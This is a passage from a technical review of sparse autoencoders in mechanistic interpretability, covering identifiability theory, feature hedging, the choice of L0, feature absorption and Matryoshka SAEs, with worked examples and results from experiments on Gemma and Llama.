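The theorem also requires a cumulative coherence of at most 1/4. No arrangement of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can meet this requirement with more than seven features active at once. Another condition, which contains a factor of 84, fails even with one active feature. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that the limit on the number of features comes from their use of coherence in the proof. So the theorem doesn't guarantee recovery at typical SAE sizes, but recovery may still be possible.

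TopK has no penalty on the size of codes, so it avoids the tilt. If $K$ equals the true $k$ and there is no noise, the true dictionary with the right codes has zero loss. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem implies that no essentially different dictionary of the same size can also have zero loss. The remaining question is whether an SAE can produce the right codes.

### What a one-step encoder cannot do

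If three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and at most two features are active at once, with no negative strengths, then every point in the plane has exactly one valid code. The strength of feature 1 is one linear function of the activation when feature 2 is also active, and a different linear function when feature 3 is. A ReLU latent applies the same linear function whenever it fires, so it cannot return the right strength in both cases.

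*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity must leave an amortisation gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together, even where an iterative search would find the codes. The theorem concerns recovering all possible sparse codes, so an encoder may still do well on the feature combinations common in its training data.

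*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with the same three directions. The features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder's weights are the transpose of the true dictionary. The encoder returns 0.3 for the first feature and zero for the others. No method could have recovered the original strengths, because the three directions sum to zero and subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. But that subtraction gives a sparser code of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which rebuilds the activation exactly, and the encoder doesn't return that code either.

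The errors in the codes can cause errors in the dictionary, because an SAE's loss depends on both. If the true dictionary requires codes that the encoder cannot compute, another dictionary whose codes are easier to compute may have a lower loss.

### How sparse would the features have to be?

The encoder's difficulty disappears when features occur one at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that, in the limit where each feature is almost never active, the true dictionary is an optimal solution for an SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, and the SAE returns the correct codes. The solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as features. They assume that any two features' directions are at least 90 degrees apart, so that one feature cannot activate another's latent.

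Suppose features are independent and we want at most 1% of the activations with any active feature to contain two or more. The average number of active features must then be about 0.02, which leaves 98% of activations with none. SAEs for language models commonly have dozens of active latents on each token.

Extreme sparsity guarantees recovery in this analysis but may not be necessary. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, generated 768-dimensional activations from 1,000 features, with about ten active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder weights had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its direction. TopK recovered 85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none. For ReLU, the best cosine similarity for each feature averaged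 0.21, not far above the 0.15 or so expected from 16,000 random directions. Encoder weights need not align with the dictionary even in a good SAE, so the score may understate what ReLU learned. Still, the large difference between variants trained on the same data shows that recovery depends heavily on the fitting procedure.

### Minima that blend features

An SAE can also settle in a poor minimum when a better one exists. Tang and colleagues describe a case with two perpendicular features that never occur together and an SAE with two latents, where only the stronger latent fires on each input. If latent 1 fires for both features, its column is $(1/2, 1/2)$, halfway between them, and latent 2 never fires, then the SAE reconstructs each feature as $(1/2, 1/2)$, with a squared error of 1/2. With one latent for each feature, the error would be zero.

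No small change to the weights reduces the total error. As long as latent 1 fires for both features and latent 2 for neither, every reconstruction lies on a single line, and the total error cannot fall below 1. Latent 2 therefore gets no gradient. An analyst would find one latent that responds to two concepts unrelated in the data.

Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. Almost any way of dividing the features into groups, with one latent firing for each group, gives a partial minimum with positive loss, provided that an encoder can produce that firing pattern and some group contains more than one feature. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss while the firing pattern stays the same. Gradient descent changes both, so it can escape from some of these points.

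An SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B reached a lower final loss when its inactive latents were reset after 5,000 steps than it did without the reset. This suggests that the original run had been stuck, although the reset also let the SAE use capacity that had been idle.

They also show that an SAE can reach zero loss without any latent matching a true feature. If two latents may fire for one feature, they can point 45 degrees to either side of it and add up to the right vector. This requires allowing more active latents than there are active features. If only one latent may fire, its column has to lie along the feature. The result is therefore consistent with Garfinkle and Hillar, who limit each code to the true number of active features and have no surplus columns. In practice, people training SAEs don't know how many features are active or how many there are in total.

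Both results concern an approximate loss that treats each feature as if it occurred alone. The approximation error is at most $m^2 q^2 C$, where $q is the highest probability that any one feature is active and $C$ is the largest squared error on any activation. When $q = 1/m$, this bound equals $C$, so it places no useful limit on the error. The approximation is reliable only when far fewer than one feature is active on average, so the theorems do not strictly cover the test with ten active features.

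### A stable dictionary can have unstable codes

We don't know the true features of a real network, so we can't check a dictionary against them, but we can compare the dictionaries from two training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. The paper treats this as a minimum requirement, since two runs that disagree cannot both have found the true features.

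Their first theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. Consider a dictionary that contains the four directions

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 \propto (1, 0.5), \quad d_4 \propto (0.5, 1),$$

each scaled to length 1. The activation $(1, 1)$ equals $d_1 + d_2$, but it also equals $0.745\,d_3 + 0.745\,d_4$. Both codes use two latents and leave no error. Two SAEs could share this dictionary exactly and still report entirely different latents as active. An L1 penalty would break the tie in favour of the second code, whose entries have a smaller sum, but TopK has no such penalty. The theorem says that dictionaries like this exist, for any number of active latents from two up to the number of dimensions. It does not say that training produces them.

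The second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly determined. Two SAEs of the same size must each satisfy the following:

- The restricted isometry property holds for the latents active on any two activations taken together. Nelson and colleagues do not require it for combinations that never occur, so they can estimate it from data.
- For every latent, some two activations have that latent and no other in common.
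- Among activations with the same active latents, the strengths vary freely enough to fill a region with positive volume.
- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error is small on all of them.

The difference between the two SAEs is then at most proportional to the reconstruction error. The proof uses the geometry of intersecting planes. It matches each set of active latents in one SAE to a set in the other, and finds individual columns where the sets overlap. While formalising the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that their original condition on varied strengths was too weak and replaced it with the one above.

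The theorem is about agreement between runs, and Nelson and colleagues caution that meeting its conditions does not establish recovery of the true features. But if the data did come from a sparse dictionary of the same size that meets the conditions, that dictionary could replace the second SAE in the proof, so the trained SAE would have to be close to the true dictionary.

The tolerance for error is very small. With 40 active latents and a dictionary that preserves lengths perfectly, the error must stay below about 1/150 of a constant that measures how varied the codes are. SAEs trained on real activations have errors far above this limit.

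### Synthetic tests of the theory

Nelson and colleagues tested several kinds of SAE on noise-free, 768-dimensional activations generated from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time. Every SAE had 4,096 latents with 40 active, matching the true dictionary size and L0. They trained each kind repeatedly with different random seeds and matched the columns of each pair of dictionaries.

Besides TopK, they tried a signed version that keeps the 40 largest outputs by absolute value and allows negative codes. They also replaced its one-step encoder with one that revises its code five times, each time accounting for the latents already active. This last model also penalized departures from restricted isometry, but adding that penalty to the one-step signed model made almost no difference.

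| | TopK | Signed TopK | Signed, multi-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, as a share of the activation's squared length | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.001 |
| Cosine similarity of dictionaries between runs | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Overlap of active latents between runs | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| The same overlap, with codes from an iterative search | 0.172 | 0.914 | 0.997 |

The true strengths in this test are positive or negative with equal probability, but TopK's codes are non-negative. Because of this misspecification, TopK needed two latents for each signed feature, or 8,192 in all, and it had only 4,096. Its poor result therefore does not show what happens under a correct model.

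The signed version with a one-step encoder is a fairer test, because its dictionary size, L0 and signs were all correct and the data had no noise. It still left 32% of the squared length unexplained, and two runs agreed on only about half of the active latents. When an iterative search replaced the encoder after training, the overlap rose to 0.914, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder rather than the dictionary. Building the better encoder into training removed nearly all the remaining disagreement. The multi-step model probably found the true directions, since its error was 0.001 and its runs agreed almost perfectly, but the table compares runs only with each other and not with those directions.

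Random directions are a favourable case because they overlap little. When Nelson and colleagues drew the true directions from clusters, the similarity between runs of the multi-step model fell to 0.932 and the overlap of active latents fell to 0.873.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues got less encouraging results with non-negative features, for which the sign constraint in ordinary SAEs is correct. Given the true dictionary, an iterative search recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. But the directions in the SAEs' learned dictionaries were substantially wrong, and running the same search on those dictionaries after training hardly helped. A later search did help the signed SAEs of Nelson and colleagues, because their dictionaries were already good. A better encoder may therefore be needed during training, when it can still affect what the dictionary learns.

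Replacing the one-step encoder may not be enough for large problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried classical dictionary learning, which instead alternates between an iterative search for codes and an update of the dictionary. With 100 features, it recovered the codes with a correlation of about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. With 5,000 features, the cosine similarity between the learned dictionary's columns and the true directions was only about 0.25. The iterative search could still recover the codes at that size when given the true dictionary, so the activations held enough information to do so, but the training procedure did not find the true directions.

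## What is learned when the dictionary is too small or too sparse?

If an SAE has too few latents, or is allowed to use too few of them at once, its population-optimal dictionary differs from the true features. The smallest case can be solved by hand.

### One latent for two features

Suppose a network has two features, "dog" and "labrador", with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1. "Labrador" occurs only with "dog". An activation equals $f_1$ with probability $a$, $f_1 + f_2$ with probability $b$, and zero otherwise.

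We fit an SAE with one latent, no bias and no sparsity penalty. Its column $d$ has length 1, and its encoder is tied to the decoder, which means that it uses the same vector. The reconstruction is then $(d \cdot x)\,d$, the projection of $x$ onto $d$. By Pythagoras, the squared error is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$, so the population loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 - d^\top M d, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} a+b & b \\ b & b \end{pmatrix}.$$

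Only the second term depends on $d$. The loss is lowest when $d$ is the leading eigenvector of $M$, the one with the largest eigenvalue. This eigenvector lies at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2b}{a}.$$

| "Dog" alone ($a$) | Both ($b$) | Best angle from "dog" | Error at the best angle | Error along "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 16.8° | 0.070 | 0.100 |
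| 0.1 | 0.3 | 40.3° | 0.046 | 0.300 |

The optimum is the true "dog" direction only if "labrador" never occurs. A small tilt of $\theta$ radians adds about $\theta^2$ to the error when "dog" occurs alone, but removes about $2\theta$ when both features are present, so a small enough tilt always reduces the overall error.

With a million activations, the estimated angle in the first row would typically fall within about 0.05° of 16.8°, so nearly all the error is target error. The latent's direction is not well specified, because it depends on how often the features occur. Only the share of dogs that are labradors changes between the two rows, but the latent rotates by more than 23°.

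How much the tilt matters depends on how the latent is used. The latent fires exactly when "dog" is present, so it remains a perfect detector of dogs. Its strength is less reliable, because in the first row it is 0.96 for a dog of another breed and 1.25 for a labrador. An analyst who steers the network by adding the latent's column also adds about 30% as much "labrador" as "dog".

A sparsity penalty does not correct the tilt. Adding an L1 penalty of weight 0.1 moves the optimum by less than 0.2° in either row, and away from "dog". Replacing the squared error with its square root moves the optimum more, to exactly "dog" in the first row and to halfway between the two features in the second.

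### Feature hedging in trained SAEs

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use that term for this mixing of correlated features into one latent when the dictionary has too few latents. They trained one-latent SAEs, this time with biases, on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 1 was active a quarter of the time, and they varied how feature 2 depended on it.

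| Relation between the features | Chance of feature 2 with feature 1 | Chance of feature 2 without feature 1 | Feature 2 in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | positive, about a quarter of feature 1's share |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | negative |

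The eigenvector formula predicts a ratio of 0.24 for the nested case, close to the observed quarter even though it leaves out the bias and the penalty.

The bias explains the signs in the other rows. It adds the same vector to every reconstruction, and that vector can include some of feature 2. If the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is active, the squared error is lowest when the bias contains the average amount of feature 2 when feature 1 is inactive, and the latent's column contains the change in that average when feature 1 is active. That change is zero for independent features, positive for the next two rows and negative for the last. In the independent case, the trained bias contained feature 2 with a strength of 0.2, which equals the feature's probability.

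This calculation leaves out the penalty, which mattered in one case. According to Chanin and colleagues, a latent that contains some of a positively correlated feature also fires when that feature occurs alone, and a strong penalty on this extra firing prevents the mixing. Mixing nested features causes no extra firing, and neither does a negative component, so raising the penalty did not help in those cases. With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly in the positively correlated and anti-correlated cases, which shows that the shortage of latents had caused the mixing.

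*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reached a compatible result for L1 dictionary learning with ideal codes instead of an encoder. A missing feature can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each latent is off. But if "labrador" never occurs while the "dog" latent is off, an optimal dictionary has to mix some of the "labrador" direction into that latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a feature that meets them might still end up in a latent.

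Changing the loss has not solved the problem in real networks. In an earlier post, also called *Feature Hedging* (2025), the same researchers trained with squared error and then switched to its square root. This removed the mixing in their two-feature examples, but it failed in a larger synthetic test when they made the correlated features more frequent, and also when a general feature never occurred without one of its specific ones. They found no obvious difference for SAEs trained on a language model.

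### Measuring hedging without known features

If a latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, giving that feature a latent should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues tested this prediction to look for hedging in language models.

They took a trained SAE, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on the same further 250 million tokens. For each old latent $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the difference between its column in the enlarged SAE and its column in the original. The hedging degree is

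$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i \rVert\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of old latents, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the 64 new columns, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the span of 64 random directions. The subtraction is there to remove overlap that would occur by chance. They use the decoder because feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's firing, should change only the general latent's encoder.

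The SAEs measured on Gemma-2-2b, a language model from Google, had 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was far higher in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as the dictionaries grew but did not reach zero at any size. The number of latents affected hedging much more than L0 or the layer did.

The trend fits the theory, but the random baseline may be too low. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of any vector. Differences between two training runs probably concentrate in the directions where activations vary most, and new latents are likely to point there too. The overlap could then exceed the baseline without any hedging. It also depends on how many latents the experimenter adds, so it is useful for comparing SAEs but does not measure how much of a latent comes from other features.

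In one example of what the measure picks up, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. The theory predicts this kind of pair, although they chose this one because it had the largest change.

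In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested narrow dictionaries on synthetic data closer in scale to a language model. They generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents. They scored each latent as a detector of the feature nearest to its column, using F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to do better. We cannot attribute the whole gap to hedging, because the features also overlapped and many were nested. But with stronger correlations between features, explained variance generally rose while F1 fell slightly, as we would expect if SAEs use correlations to reconstruct features that have no latent.

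### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if it is allowed to use too few of them at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0, the average number active at once, was 2. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature.

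They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, but training moved away from it. The latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a positive component of feature 0. These components became negative when the correlations were made negative, and no mixing appeared when there was no correlation. Negative components could be common in language models, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter".

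Their larger test had 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features. An earlier post on this work, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, attributes the errors at high L0 to the problem Tang and colleagues described, in which spare active latents let wrong dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly.

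Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. The theorem covers perpendicular features and a TopK SAE with a tied encoder and no biases. The proof tilts latent $i$ of the correct dictionary slightly towards feature $j$, so that its column is proportional to $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$. Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features.

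- If latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but its own latent does not make the top $K$, the error from $j$ falls by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$.
- If both latents fire, or feature $j$ is absent, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

For a small tilt the first effect is larger, so the loss falls if any activation contains more than $K$ features. Matching $K$ to the average number of features per activation is therefore not enough with TopK. If the five features above were independent, 32% of activations would contain three or more of them, and training would move a TopK SAE with $K = 2$ away from the correct dictionary. BatchTopK reduces this problem by letting the number of active latents vary between activations.

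The theorem does not quite match the experiments. It predicts a positive component whenever the features occur together, even if they are independent or negatively correlated, but the trained SAEs showed no mixing for independent features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. The likely reason is that the theorem does not include a bias. A trained SAE can put the average amount of an omitted feature into its bias, as in the one-latent experiments, so only the correlations between features affect its latents.

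An SAE that starts training with too low an L0 can keep wrong features even after L0 is corrected. In the 50-feature data, the experimenters moved L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 during training. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, while those that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. The experimenters suspect that the mixed latents form a local minimum that is hard to leave.

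The earlier post describes a possible remedy. In a small example with 20 features and a true L0 of 5, the researchers trained one SAE on the sum of two losses. They computed one with an L0 of 4 and the other with an L0 of 8, and gave the second twenty times the weight. The SAE recovered all the features, although neither L0 was correct. They have shown this only in that example, where they could check the result against the true features while adjusting the weight.

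The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, the cleanest latents appeared near an L0 of 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. Some mixing remained even at that L0 because the dictionary was too small.

### Why reconstruction plots reject the correct dictionary

Researchers commonly compare types of SAE by plotting reconstruction error against L0. They prefer the type with the lower error at each L0, and treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference.

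Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied this comparison to the 50-feature data, where they could build an SAE with the correct directions. At an L0 of 5, the correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, which had mixed latents. The trained SAE also had lower error at other L0 values below the true L0 of 11. A researcher whose new method found the true features would see higher error on the plot and would probably discard the method.

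This gap may overstate the benefit of mixing, because the correct SAE had its biases fixed at zero while the trained one could learn them. The direction of the result does not depend on this difference in biases, since a successful run must reach a lower loss than the true dictionary whenever that dictionary does not minimise the loss.

Reconstruction can also mislead when it is used to compare different types of SAE. In the SynthSAEBench tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These had the highest explained variance but poor F1 scores. When they put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features' directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the true features less well.

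### Choosing L0 from the dictionary

If reconstruction cannot identify the right L0, trainers need some other signal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine between all pairs of dictionary columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. If two perpendicular columns each take on a component of 0.3 of the same frequent feature, their cosine rises from 0 to $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average. In the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it stayed close to that when the experimenters forced the features to overlap by using only 40 dimensions.

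For Gemma-2-2b, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values. $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, probes restricted to a few latents were best at recognising labelled concepts at about the same L0. Llama-3.2-1b gave a similar result. Most of the open-source SAEs whose L0 they could look up had values below 100, so many published dictionaries may be too sparse.

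The agreement between the two measures is useful evidence because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels. However, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one. In layer 5 of Gemma, probing worked best at the bend in the curve, near an L0 of 200, but the curve's lowest point is somewhere in a long, nearly flat stretch away from the bend. The link between $c_{\text{dec}}$ and probing also weakens at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using both where labels exist, and think $c_{\text{dec}}$ is most valuable for models of biology or chemistry, where labels may not exist.

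Some limits of $c_{\text{dec}}$ come from its definition. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, as large as the cosine produced by a shared component of 0.13, so mild mixing is hard to detect. The measure also penalizes overlap, so if the network represents related concepts with similar directions, the correct dictionary could score worse than one that spreads them apart. Rotating a whole dictionary leaves every cosine unchanged, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ cannot distinguish the true directions from a rotated copy of them.

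A single L0 may not suit all latents either. In layer 12 of Gemma, most projections of activations onto the dictionary's columns were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a separate group of large projections also appeared at 750. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK on the probing tasks at high L0. Their L0 also stayed near the true value in synthetic data over a wide range of penalty weights.

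## What is learned when one concept implies another?

An SAE can learn the wrong dictionary even when it has enough latents, the data is noise-free, and it reconstructs every activation perfectly. This can happen when one feature implies another, as "labrador" implies "dog", because two dictionaries then fit the data perfectly and the wrong one is sparser.

### Two dictionaries for dogs

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ again be the perpendicular directions of "dog" and "labrador", each of length 1. An activation equals $f_1$ with probability 0.3, $f_1 + f_2$ with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. Either of these dictionaries can rebuild all the activations with two latents:

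| | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $f_1$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Code for a dog of another breed | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Code for a labrador | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, \sqrt{2})$ |
| Average L1 cost | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute the merged codes. If the first latent has weights $f_1 - f_2$ and the second has weights $\sqrt{2}f_2$, the activation $f_1$ produces 1 and 0, while $f_1 + f_2$ produces 0 and $\sqrt{2}$.

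Without a bias, no dictionary that reconstructs the data can have a lower L1 penalty than the merged dictionary. By the triangle inequality, the strengths in a code must add up to at least the length of the activation, and in the merged dictionary they always add up to exactly that length.

In the merged dictionary, the first latent's column is exactly the "dog" direction, but the latent fires for every dog except labradors, an error called feature absorption. In feature hedging, the error is in the column instead.

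Garfinkle and Hillar's uniqueness theorem does not cover this case, because every activation with "labrador" also contains "dog". We cannot tell from the activations alone that the merged dictionary is wrong, because a network with one feature for labradors and another for all other dogs could produce exactly the same activations. We call the merged dictionary wrong only because we built the example from "dog" and "labrador".

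### The first account of absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the first account of this failure. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, and it recovered all of them when the features were independent. But when one specific feature could occur only with a more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

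They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. In the proof, they change the true dictionary gradually into the merged one as a number $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. The encoder weights are $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2$, and the columns are $f_1$ and $f_2 + \delta f_1$. Reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$, and with the probabilities above the L1 penalty is $0.3 + 0.1(2 - \delta)$, which falls as $\delta$ grows.

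This formula overstates the saving, because the second column grows longer as $\delta$ rises. If we rescale it to length 1, the cost becomes

$$0.3 + 0.1\big(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\big).$$

The loss still decreases throughout, from 0.50 to 0.44, so the conclusion holds. Because it falls as soon as $\delta$ leaves zero, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, and training would move away from it.

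Feature strengths probably vary in real networks. Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary and found partial absorption. When both features had strength 1, the general latent fired at only 0.22, and when the general feature's strength was 0.75, the general latent did not fire at all. These numbers are consistent with the specific latent always adding about 0.78 of the general direction and the general latent supplying any remainder. Absorption also occurred without strict implication. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

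Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. That test had 12 features and an L0 of 2, but its firing probabilities imply a true L0 of 2.14. The true dictionary therefore required slightly more active latents than the SAE could use, while a merged one required only 1.90. With a high enough L0, both dictionaries could have reached zero error, so the loss would have been the same for both.

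### Shrinkage from the L1 penalty

As the single-feature example showed, an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$ also makes each active latent too weak by $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the two latents that fire for a labrador in the true dictionary are each too weak by 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.02. In the merged dictionary only one latent fires, so the error is 0.01. Merging therefore improves reconstruction as well as sparsity, and it lowers the total loss over all the activations from 0.095 to 0.084.

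Dorrell measured this shrinkage in an SAE trained with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The penalty's weight predicts a typical shortfall of 2.32 along the column of an active latent, and the measured median over latents was 2.38.

An encoder can underestimate feature strengths even without an L1 penalty, and this can change which feature looks strongest. In a second example from Cui and colleagues, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two partly cancel because they point in opposite directions. An encoder with the correct weights returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature looks like the strongest.

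### The latent that missed "short"

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a general feature that they could label. They chose a word's first letter, which the word itself implies. They showed Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then prompted it for the first letter of a new word. They trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the new word and compared the probes' predictions with those of the Gemma Scope SAEs.

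In one SAE from layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085 fired on variants of "short" instead. Its column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually does.

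They then tested whether the model used that component. Switching off latent 1085 lowered the model's score for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent's column, switching the latent off had no significant effect. The missing S information was therefore in the "short" latent, and the model relied on it.

### How often does absorption happen?

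To measure absorption at scale, Chanin and colleagues first found the latent, or group of latents, that detects each letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of these latents. They counted such a word as absorbed if switching off some other latent affected the spelling much more than switching off any of the rest, and if that latent's column pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

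Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs trained on other models. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. The measured rates are probably underestimates, because the test misses cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed content. The test also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

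*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, adapted the absorption measure to cover partial and shared absorption at every layer. In a worked example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a latent misses three of ten words starting with S, and other latents cover all three, so the absorption rate is 30%. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

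Absorption rates may differ for other concepts, because first letters are unusually easy to absorb. Thousands of words imply each letter, and many latents respond to a single word. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts. We also know little about how noisy the absorption score is. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's other scores but left this one out because it diagnoses one specific failure, not overall quality.

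### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and requires the first few to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

plus any sparsity penalty, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of increasing sizes. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

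Suppose the "dog" latent comes first and must also reconstruct activations alone. The squared error of this first level is 2 on each labrador if the latent does not fire, and 1 if it does. Labradors make up 10% of activations, so absorption raises the average squared error by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it lowers the penalties over the two levels by only about 0.03, so it no longer reduces the total loss.

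The remedy also worked well in practice. Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.05 for their Matryoshka SAE, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE at the same L0. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE, but it explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words that fired on the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily" because the name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent that covered the name.

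With fixed sizes, however, every level includes the first 2,048 latents, so the nesting gives no protection when a general latent and a specific one are both in that group. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, which avoids this problem, but the fixed sizes scored slightly better.

The larger drawback is hedging. Chanin and colleagues point out in their work on feature hedging that the inner levels are narrow SAEs, so they mix correlated features as narrow SAEs do. In the dog example, the first level has only one latent, and the best column for that level alone is tilted 16.8° towards "labrador". The best column for the two levels together, leaving out penalties and biases, is tilted 9°. Reducing the first level's weight to a quarter reduces the tilt to 4°, but also reduces the extra error that discourages absorption from 0.1 to 0.025. Chanin and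 colleagues improved Matryoshka SAEs by adjusting these weights, but did not eliminate either hedging or absorption.

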